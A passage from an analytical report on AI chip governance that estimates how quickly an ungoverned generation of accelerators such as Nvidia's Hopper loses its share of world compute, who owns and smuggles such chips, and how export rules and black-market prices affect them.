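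Replacing chips already sold would cost far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. About 1.7 million B200s would match their peak arithmetic performance and cost $57 billion to $73 billion, at Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 each. Buying replacements would not reduce the number of old chips unless someone also collected them.

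### How quickly do governance proposals expect old chips to fade?

Most proposals for hardware-enabled governance have to deal with a large stock of chips that never had controls. An ungoverned generation poses nearly the same problem, so the proposals' assumptions about turnover are relevant.

Some papers give no timetable. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) says the importance of older chips "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the trend towards more powerful chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects existing chips to remain in use for "a substantial transition period" while governed ones spread. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that the stock of chips without controls will keep growing until developers have built the controls.

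CNAS's figures, which Ansari cites, add up to five and a half to eight years for developing secure chips and spreading them through the world's stock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives only two to five years for new, more secure chips, including the time they take to saturate that stock.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development after 2.7 to 3.9 years. Adding time for design and manufacture brings the estimated total to 3.7 to 7.9 years.

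| What has to happen | Time assumed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop and make more secure chips | 1 to 4 years | A mask change took Nvidia months, but it added no new security features |
| New chips take over sales | Not given separately | Blackwell took about half a year to reach nearly 70% of revenue |
| Old chips leave frontier training | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years, with a median of 3.9 |
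| Old chips stop earning money | No estimate | Some A100s have a customer until 2029, nine years after release |
| Old chips stop working | No estimate | About nine in ten probably still work after six years |

The figure for frontier training agrees quite well with the historical record, though its upper end only reaches the historical median. An owner who can't buy newer chips might keep using its existing ones for longer.

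The frontier lifespans are measured from a chip's release, but Nvidia was still selling Hoppers three years after release. A Hopper sold in late 2025 will be only six years old in late 2031 and will probably still work. Two years looks much too short for new chips to saturate the stock if saturation means that the old ones are gone, but it is more plausible if saturation means that new chips greatly outnumber them.

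The development estimates may also be too short if the first design fails. A 2024 RAND report quoted by Ansari says more research is needed to keep these mechanisms secure when an adversary physically has the chip. Shavit expects that finding the flaws will often take several rounds. If a second flaw turned up in start-up code after the repaired chips went on sale, the manufacturer would need another five to twelve months, and the chips sold since the first repair would be ungoverned too.

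### Is it enough for new chips to outnumber the old?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that old chips still need to be tracked down even as new ones are produced, because the risk depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not just on their share of the total. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans.

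Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring for any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, about 290 H100s, less than 0.01% of the Hoppers Nvidia has sold, could reach 10^24 operations in 100 days. Selling more repaired chips would not prevent someone from using existing chips this way.

The limit is deliberately low, and a government that worries only about the largest training runs could tolerate many more missing chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think governing the moving frontier will probably be enough, because developers with more compute can use their better models to build defenses. They still want a census of older chips, inspections, and a recall of some chips to add controls. They expect the census to reach very high coverage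 fairly easily, but they don't expect it to prove that no government has a secret data center.

Inspectors would need a nearly complete count of chips to enforce even a fairly relaxed limit. Shavit points out that they can't reliably detect training runs small enough to fit on the chips they don't monitor. Suppose inspectors want to rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft agreement's limit. About 29,000 H100s could do it in 100 days, so with 4 million Hoppers in the world, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them.

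## How fast does its share of world compute shrink?

An ungoverned generation's share of world compute falls mainly because people keep buying newer chips, and hardly at all because old ones fail. World compute grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate the share of a fixed stock halves about every nine months. Nvidia's H100s and H200s made up about a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025. They are probably down to about 8% now, and would reach 1% in early 2029 if growth continued at this pace. That is far from certain, because it depends on companies spending far more on chips every year.

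### The share formula

Suppose sales of the faulty chip have ended, so the ungoverned stock can only shrink. The calculation needs five quantities:

- K is the ungoverned stock when sales end, in H100-equivalents.
- W is world compute at the same moment, including K.
- d is the yearly loss rate of the ungoverned chips. If 1% of them fail each year, d is 0.01.
- g is the factor by which world compute grows each year, after subtracting retired chips. If it doubles, g is 2.
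- t is the number of years since sales ended.

After t years the ungoverned stock is K × e^(−dt). World compute is W × g^t, which is the same as W × e^(t ln g). Dividing the first by the second gives:

share = (K ÷ W) × e^(−(ln g + d)t)

The share has halved when (ln g + d)t equals ln 2, so:

share half-life = ln 2 ÷ (ln g + d)

A generation's share of world compute falls from a to b in ln(a ÷ b) ÷ (ln g + d) years, where g is the factor by which world compute grows each year and d is the fraction of the generation lost each year. If world compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and losses are 1% a year, the share halves in 0.693 ÷ (0.956 + 0.010) ≈ 0.72 years, or just under nine months.

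Growth contributes 95 times as much as failures to that denominator. Even if 9% of the chips failed each year, the half-life would only drop from 8.6 months to 7.9. (Here d is 0.094 instead of 0.09 because it is a continuous rate.) Epoch AI found something similar when it estimated how much Nvidia compute was in operation up to the end of 2024. The total grew 2.3-fold a year whether Epoch assumed an average chip lifespan of three, five or nine years.

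Without new sales, though, the share might not fall. If nobody bought another accelerator and all chips failed at 1% a year, g would be 0.99. Its logarithm, about −0.01, would cancel d exactly, so the ungoverned share would stay constant.

Doubling a generation's starting share of world compute adds only one half-life to the time it takes to fall to any lower level. At 2.6-fold growth, a generation that starts with 60% of world compute takes 4.2 years to reach 1%, compared with 3.1 years for one that starts with 20%.

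### Hopper's share at the end of 2025

Nvidia's Jensen Huang disclosed that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, for about $100 billion. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a separate estimate of 4.3 million, based on Nvidia's revenue and reported chip prices. For the newer Blackwell chips, the estimate is 2.54 million, about 15% lower than Nvidia's own count of 3 million.

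China received two weaker versions of the H100. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s, which count as one H100-equivalent each, and about 1.5 million H20s. An H20 does 15% as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so all the H20s together add only about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Four million is a fifth of that. The share would be 23% with the higher Hopper count and the Chinese versions, and 19% with Nvidia's lower Hopper count and its higher Blackwell count. The choice between these counts moves the date when the share reaches 1% by less than three months.

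The world total is less certain than Nvidia's part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these figures, gives most of its estimates a 90% range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For example, Epoch AI originally estimated sales of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at 2.5 million, then cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 4% of the world total.

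Here is how a stock that starts at 20% would fade at different growth rates, with losses of 1% a year:

| World compute grows each year by | Share half-life | Time to reach 5% | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.5 months | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 2.6 times | 8.6 months | 1.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 2.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 20 months | 3.3 years | 7.2 years |
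| 1.2 times | 43 months | 7.2 years | 15.6 years |

The top row is close to what happened in 2025, when world compute roughly tripled. The 2.6-fold figure for the year to mid-2026 comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

### Do the sales data fit?

Hopper's share has already fallen about as fast as the formula predicts. The first six rows below add up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The December 2025 row uses the 20 million total, and the last row applies 2.6-fold growth to the June 2025 figure.

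| End of | World compute sold since 2022 (million H100-equivalents) | H100s and H200s (million) | Hopper share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 59% |
| September 2024 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 59% |
| December 2024 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 52% |
| March 2025 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 41% |
| June 2025 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 33% |
| September 2025 | 16.5 | 4.3 | 26% |
| December 2025 | 20 | 4.3 | 22% |
| June 2026 | 33 | 4.3 | 13% |

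Hopper's share of world compute stayed at 59% for most of 2024 because Nvidia sold enough Hoppers to keep pace with growth in the total. After Blackwell arrived, the share fell from 52% in December 2024 to 22% in December 2025, a half-life of about nine and a half months, even though Nvidia sold another 0.7 million Hoppers that year. Without those sales, the share would have fallen to 18%.

The last row isn't an independent test, since it uses the same growth rate as the projection. It also leaves out any H200s that Nvidia sold to China in 2026, which would raise the share slightly. But recent TPU shipments suggest that growth hasn't collapsed. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, equal to half the Hopper stock. It shipped half as much in the previous quarter and about 0.8 million a year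 earlier.

Two older generations provide a better test. In Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's installed compute, the share from Volta, the V100's generation, fell from 63% in early 2021 to 12% in late 2022, a half-life of about nine months. The share from Ampere, the A100's generation, fell from 87% in late 2022 to 21% in late 2024, a half-life of about a year. Nvidia's installed compute grew 2.3-fold a year over the longer period, for which the formula gives a half-life of ten months. Ampere's share fell more slowly, probably in part because Nvidia was still selling A100s in 2023.

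These figures cover only Nvidia's chips and count 16-bit operations, so they can't be compared directly with the world shares above. They still show that the nine-month half-life is not just a result of the recent boom.

The A100s that are left probably make up only 1% to 2% of world compute, despite the strong demand to rent them.

### Better chips or bigger budgets?

Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount of computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales of computing power can grow because each dollar buys more performance or because buyers spend more dollars. The difference matters for the forecast because chip designers can keep improving price-performance for a long time, but spending can't outgrow the economy forever.

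Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys rose 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation. For compute to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, spending must have grown about 68% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68). This is close to the growth in hyperscalers' total capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at about 70% a year.

Because the two factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit:

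ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.40 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.44

Improvement in price-performance accounts for a bit over two-fifths of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The 90% range for price-performance improvement is 36% to 66% a year, which would put its share of the growth between a third and 55%.

There is a problem with this calculation, which is that the two trends cover different periods. The growth trend starts in 2024, whereas the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also publishes spending by chip and quarter, so we can compare the same years directly:

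| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23 times | 1.91 times |
| Performance sold | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Part of the growth due to price-performance | 15% | 57% |

Growth in 2024 came overwhelmingly from bigger budgets, as companies rushed to buy H100s. In 2025 it came mostly from better chips. (The data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so the spending increase for that year is slightly too high.)

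The 57% is a little high for our purposes because its performance measure, unlike the H100-equivalent, counts 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 is about one and a half times as fast as the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic, but the two are equal in H100-equivalents. If we count only 8-bit operations, performance per dollar rose about 1.7-fold in 2025 and explains roughly half the growth. The simple estimate of two-fifths is therefore roughly right as an average, but it doesn't fit either year well.

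### Price-performance improves in bursts

Between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. The H100 dominated sales throughout, and its price fell slowly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then, as buyers switched to Blackwell, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

Over longer periods the bursts average out. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar thus grew 37-fold over nine years, or 49% a year. The exact match with the 2023–2025 trend is partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the trend isn't just a side effect of Blackwell's launch.

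The average also depends on which companies make the chips. In 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, while the H20 delivered a third as much as the H100. Part of the TPU's advantage is that its price is what Google pays its supplier, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. World compute could therefore grow for a while without any improvement in the technology if more of the money went to chips with lower margins.

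A new chip can be worse value than its predecessor by this measure. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the v6e but costs Google almost three times as much. Google presumably accepts the higher cost because the v7 has much more memory.

The next burst may come from Rubin, which Nvidia rates at 8.8 H100-equivalents. About 450,000 Rubins would match the compute of all 4 million H100s and H200s. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Epoch also found some signs that growth in quarterly sales was slowing further, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and may be a lull between generations.

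A forecast can be far off if it uses the wrong period. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI, in an earlier estimate that included that year, put the trend since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, which gives a half-life of seven months. A forecast based only on price-performance in the first half of 2024 would have greatly overestimated how long Hopper would stay relevant.

### If spending stops growing

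Capital spending on AI chips and data centers probably can't keep rising 68% a year for very long. Epoch AI expected it to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. At that growth rate, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $2.8 trillion in 2028. AI companies' revenue is growing fast enough to make this conceivable, but the spending already takes up most of the biggest buyers' operating profits.

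Compute would keep growing even if annual spending stayed flat. At 2.6-fold growth, the world has about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 32 million of them sold that year. If buyers spent the same amount in 2027 and each dollar bought 49% more, they would get another 48 million, nearly doubling the total.

This table shows Hopper's share at the end of each year in four scenarios that all start from 52 million, with the Hopper stock losing 1% a year:

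| What happens from 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World compute keeps growing 2.6-fold | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending stays flat, price-performance rises 49% a year | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Spending halves and stays there, price-performance rises 49% a year | 5.2% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Spending stays flat, price-performance rises 6% a year | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

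If chip spending stayed flat, Hopper's share of world compute would fall to 1% in the second half of 2030 instead of early 2029. Even after a crash that halved spending, its share would be below 2% by the end of 2030. This is mostly because the dilution has already happened, since more than half of all the compute ever sold was sold in 2026.

A generation whose key leaks at the start of a downturn would keep its share of world compute for longer. Suppose a generation has 40% of world compute when its key leaks, and repaired chips replace it immediately, but spending stops growing at the same time. In the long run, growth in world compute then settles towards 1.5-fold a year, the rate from price-performance alone, and the share halves every 20 months. The 1.5-fold row of the earlier table is a better guide to this case than the 2.6-fold row.

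The flat-spending scenarios also ignore the retirement of other chips. This is reasonable while growth is fast. When world compute grows 2.6-fold a year, scrapping every chip more than two years old would remove only about 15% of all compute ever sold. After several years of slow growth, retirements would remove a larger share. If governed companies replaced their chips on schedule while the owners of ungoverned chips kept theirs, the ungoverned share would fall more slowly than the table shows.

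A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would slow the growth of world compute even if buyers had unlimited budgets, and it would keep an ungoverned generation relevant for longer. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base their projection of chip production through 2027 on the supply of this memory because they consider it the bottleneck. They warn that delays in building data centers could also delay the use of finished chips.

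### Counting inference capacity instead

All the shares so far count 8-bit operations. Hopper's share is shrinking much faster when measured by the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how much work a chip can do for AI agents. Li found that while the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, its capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold. At that rate, Hopper's share has a half-life of five and a half months.

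Hopper also starts from a smaller share on this measure. An H100 has about 0.04 of a GB300's capacity, so 4 million of them equal about 160,000 GB300s. From Epoch AI's spending figures, Nvidia sold roughly 1.5 million GB300s in 2025. Those alone have over nine times Hopper's capacity, before counting a single GB200 or TPU. Hopper's share was therefore below 10% at the end of 2025, about half its share of 8-bit compute. (This treats the H200 like an H100, which somewhat understates its capacity.)

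At 4.6-fold annual growth, a share of 10% would fall to 1% in a year and a half, but that growth rate may not last that long. Much of the gain came from moving to racks that link 72 chips, and buyers can't repeat that switch once nearly all new chips are in large racks.

In NVIDIA's summary of the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, a megawatt of GB300s can run about 61,400 coding agents at once, and a megawatt of H200s about 2,600. The difference is 24-fold per megawatt, compared with 41-fold per chip.

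For some chips, the 8-bit count errs in the other direction and understates their usefulness. The H20 has much less arithmetic throughput than an H100 but slightly more memory and memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million H20s count as fewer than 250,000 H100-equivalents, but for work limited by memory bandwidth they are worth more than 1.5 million H100s. A government that tracked only H100-equivalents would miss most of their usefulness for inference.

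Which measure to use depends on the danger. Inference capacity is probably the best of these measures if the concern is a rival running huge numbers of advanced agents, but arithmetic speed is a better guide if the concern is large training runs.

### Chips sold are not yet chips running

Epoch AI counts chips when sellers deliver them, but buyers still have to install them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and said later that year that it had cut this to weeks. The delay between counting a chip and using it can be longer, since Nvidia may record a sale when it ships the chip to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives the finished server.

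Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the average delay between sale and operation was three months, and about 12 million if it was six, as Epoch AI estimates. Nearly all the Hoppers had been sold early enough to be in service, so they made up between a quarter and a third of running compute, compared with a fifth of compute sold.

Counting only installed chips mostly shifts the dates. If every new chip takes three months to install, Hopper's share of running compute today equals its share of sold compute three months ago. The share's half-life stays the same, and Hopper reaches 1% in the middle of 2029 instead of the beginning. The correction would grow only if the delay did, for instance because buyers received chips faster than anyone could build powered sites for them. Rubins stored in warehouses would then reduce Hopper's share of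 sold compute long before they reduced its share of running compute.

The delay could matter a good deal in the first months after a leak, when repaired chips might already dominate sales while the ungoverned generation still supplied most of the world's AI compute. A government that relied on sales figures would think it had regained control two or three quarters too early.

### A smaller share of the same stock

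Old chips don't lose computing power when their share of the world total shrinks. The 4 million H100s and H200s have about as much as all of Nvidia's data-center chips in operation around the start of 2025, when AI was already considered powerful. Epoch AI also put that Nvidia total at roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, and Google's TPUs may have provided a comparable amount at the time.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. These figures cover its research, its training runs and most of the compute used to serve its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the Hopper stock is larger than the three companies' combined compute.

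Hopper may fall to 1% of world compute in early 2029, when the world will have about 390 million H100-equivalents. That 1% would still be about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. No single owner has all the Hoppers, though, and most belong to companies that don't want to escape any controls.

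## Who would end up holding the ungoverned chips?

Most Hopper chips belong to large American companies with little reason to escape controls. An ungoverned generation would be much more dangerous if someone who wanted to escape controls gathered a large share of it. Smuggling could probably supply a determined buyer with 5% of a generation like Hopper, but getting 20% would probably require help from a government or a very large cloud company.

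### What could one owner do with 5% or 20% of all Hoppers?

A small share of world compute can be a lot for one owner, because no single site has a large share. The largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world total.

Suppose one state or company acquires 5% or 20% of the 4 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia has sold outside China. The table compares that stock with two estimates of China's total compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 2.7 million, including what Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

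| | 5% of Hoppers | 20% of Hoppers |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Share of world compute in late 2026 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Compared with the largest data center | 13% | 53% |
| Compared with China's compute (Epoch AI) | 11% | 42% |
| Compared with China's compute (ChinaTalk) | 7% | 30% |
| Time to repeat Grok 4's training run | 73 days | 18 days |
| Coding agents it could run at once, if all were H200s | 280,000 | 1.1 million |
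| Power, including cooling | 320 megawatts | 1.3 gigawatts |

The smaller stock would be large by Chinese standards. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or half of what 5% of the Hoppers would provide. The larger stock would be about two-thirds of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates at 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

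At least one lawful owner has already gathered 5% of all Hoppers. xAI's Colossus had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank IFP. A secret owner would have a harder time because a site that draws 320 megawatts is difficult to hide. Splitting the chips among several smaller sites would make them easier to hide but would also make a large training run harder.

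### Who owns accelerators now?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of world compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. But almost 4 million of those were its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The five companies' share of Hopper chips must therefore be lower than 71%.

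Excluding Google's TPUs, the five companies own about 64% of the remaining compute, close to their 63% share in early 2024, when Hopper dominated sales. They therefore probably own around 2.5 million of the 4 million Hoppers, which leaves 1.5 million with neoclouds, other companies, universities and governments. Someone who wanted 5% of all Hoppers without buying from a hyperscaler would need 13% of those 1.5 million. For 20% of all Hoppers, they would need more than half.

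An ungoverned generation of TPUs would have far fewer owners. Inspectors could find most of the chips by visiting Google's data centers, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

The companies that train the best-known models mostly rent their chips rather than own them. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Renting is a poor way to escape controls, because the cloud company can cut off a customer even if the chip's own controls have failed.

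Bogaart and colleagues, citing Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. In Epoch AI's separate count by owner, Chinese companies hold just over 5%, but this excludes smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points.

The other 18% is spread across the rest of the world. If Hoppers followed the same pattern, about 700,000 of them would be outside both countries. A government could take over the data centers on its territory, whoever owns the chips. If the chips had a working licensing system, the seized ones would stop when their last licence ran out, perhaps within days. Ungoverned chips would keep running as long as the government could power and repair them.

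### How used accelerators change hands

Used accelerators mostly stay where they are. Cape Fear Advisors found that companies rarely move an installed rack, because a building with power, cooling and network connections is scarcer than the chips. When a contract ends, the owner usually rents the rack to a new customer or renews with the current one at a new price. Some neoclouds' loan agreements also forbid them to sell their GPU servers. A company like Meta that uses its own chips can give old ones to another internal team.

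Server design affects how easily chips can move. An eight-GPU H100 server is air-cooled and weighs about 130 kilograms. A rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs weighs about 1.4 metric tons and needs liquid cooling, so a buyer has to prepare a suitable building before it arrives. Most of the Blackwell servers that brokers advertise in Shenzhen have eight GPUs. If Nvidia sold most of a future generation in large racks, fewer of its chips would probably reach the second-hand market.

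There is no good public figure for the size of that market. Cape Fear Advisors found that loose accelerators are traded, but that none of the companies it examined uses those prices to value its equipment. Researchers can find the price of an old card, as with the $60 V100s, but not how many cards people sell each year. The best volume figures are for the smuggling trade with China, and most of those chips were apparently new.

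### How many Hoppers have smugglers moved?

Estimates of smuggling have grown. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and then combined them:

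1. **Counting chips that left the legal market.** It added up indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted or went missing. It then adjusted for allegations that may be wrong and for smuggling that nobody has detected. This gave 530,000 H100-equivalents.
2. **Counting sales inside China.** It multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gave 700,000.

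The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend heavily on guesses. In the first, investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling. Many of the allegations are also unproven, and two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing capacity allegedly smuggled. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it imported.

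Trade statistics provide some independent support. Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion exported to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, notes that this gap does not prove smuggling, though it resembles the pattern in established cases.

Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 and about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Hoppers. Using its median chip counts, that comes to roughly 280,000 smuggled Hoppers, or 7% of the 4 million. The real number could easily be half or twice that. Smugglers may already have moved more Hoppers than the 5% in the example, although they sold them to many different buyers.

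According to CNAS, one smuggler reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, 200,000 H100s would cost $10 billion and 800,000 would cost $40 billion. A government or a very large company could afford 200,000, but it would have to place more than 80 orders the size of the smuggler's, and buying so many chips at once would push up the price.

### What restricted buyers pay

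By late 2026, Chinese buyers were paying far more than American ones for Nvidia's newest chips. The factory price of a B300 server is about $550,000. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* put the Chinese price in April at about 7 million yuan ($1 million), after a crackdown on smuggling reduced supply. By October, the asking price in Shenzhen was over 17 million yuan, according to 财经杂志's *倒卖B300*. In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

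Old chips have gained value too. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers were selling for up to 600,000 yuan ($82,000) in June, about three times their price in late 2025. That is roughly $10,000 per chip if the server has eight, or as much as an A100 could earn in the United States in one to three years after running costs. It is also about 40% of the $199,000 that Nvidia's own A100 server cost when it came out in 2020. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported in December that Shenzhen sellers had run out of B300s and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

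The B300 prices are mostly asking prices, and many of the offers are fake. 财经杂志, a Chinese business magazine, followed a broker who spent almost two months looking for B300s without closing a single deal. One night he and 40 or 50 other people waited outside a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying. The others all turned out to be middlemen. He once found a server in stock, but the seller insisted he also order eight more for future delivery.

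Export restrictions don't always make chips more expensive, either. In 2024, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Nvidia legally delivered about one million GPUs to China that year, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The high prices of 2026 came after legal supply had shrunk and governments had disrupted several large smuggling operations.

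A restricted buyer can also get some chips repaired without Nvidia. For GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters visited independent shops in China that salvage working parts from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. The number of data-center chips these shops repair is unknown. They can salvage a working GPU from a failed board, but they probably can't repair one whose high-bandwidth memory has failed.

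### Chips made for China, and the rules for older ones

American export rules restrict chips by performance, not age, so the A100 still needs a licence for China six years after its release. The rules blocked the A100 and H100 in October 2022. Nvidia then made weaker versions for China, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20, and the government restricted each in turn.

| Chip | Sales to China |
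|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Need a licence since October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Legal without a licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | Legal without a licence until April 2025; the US eased the rule in July 2025, but China then restricted imports |
| H200 | The US agreed to allow sales in December 2025, with government approval |
| B200, B300 | Banned |

The US became more willing to sell the H200 once it was no longer Nvidia's best chip. In recent months the official in charge of export controls has pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. 方 reports that President Trump has said Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once newer hardware is out. If governments treat an ungoverned generation the same way, they could approve its export just as its share of world compute becomes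 small. IFP opposed H200 sales partly because Chinese labs could use the chips to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a newer rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to data centers outside China that serve Chinese companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says the rule took effect on November 19, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect after 90 days. If Chinese companies can't rent chips abroad, they have more reason to buy old ones and run them at home. B300 rents in China rose by almost 10% in the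 weeks after the announcement, while American rents were falling.

The H800 and H20, the special versions for China, are Hopper chips, so they would probably have the same root key as the H100, and a leak of that key would free them too. China legally bought about 340,000 H100-equivalents of these chips. Adding the 280,000 smuggled Hoppers brings the total to about 620,000, or roughly 14% of all Hopper capacity, before counting any H200s bought legally in 2026. Many different companies own these chips, but the Chinese government could probably gather a good part of them.

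### Would ungoverned chips sell at a premium?

Nobody has ever sold a generation of chips whose controls had failed, so any estimate of its price is inference. The chips could sell at a premium if some buyers trust an old chip that nobody can switch off more than a new one that a foreign government might disable. China's internet regulator has already demanded answers about possible American backdoors in Nvidia's chips, according to GamersNexus. If newer chips had repaired controls and working licences, smuggling them would become much less useful, and these buyers might pay more for the older ones.

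They would probably also keep the chips longer. An owner retires a working chip mainly when a new one would earn more from the same power, and a restricted buyer may not be able to get a new one at a reasonable price. At $3 million for an eight-GPU server, each B300 costs $375,000. To recover that over five years, each chip would have to earn about $11.90 an hour, compared with the $1.90 calculated earlier for an American owner. Very few old chips would be worth replacing at that price.

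China can't easily replace ungoverned chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) describes a similar argument from the research firm Alpine Macro, which expects Chinese demand and the black market to support the value of older chips.

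Chinese buyers are paying extra for the B300 and the A100 because both are scarce and illegal to export, and they pay far more for the B300 because it is faster. Neither chip has working limits on its use, so today's high prices are not evidence of a premium for freedom from controls. Ungoverned chips would carry legal risks. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. According to 方, who cites Reuters, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips.

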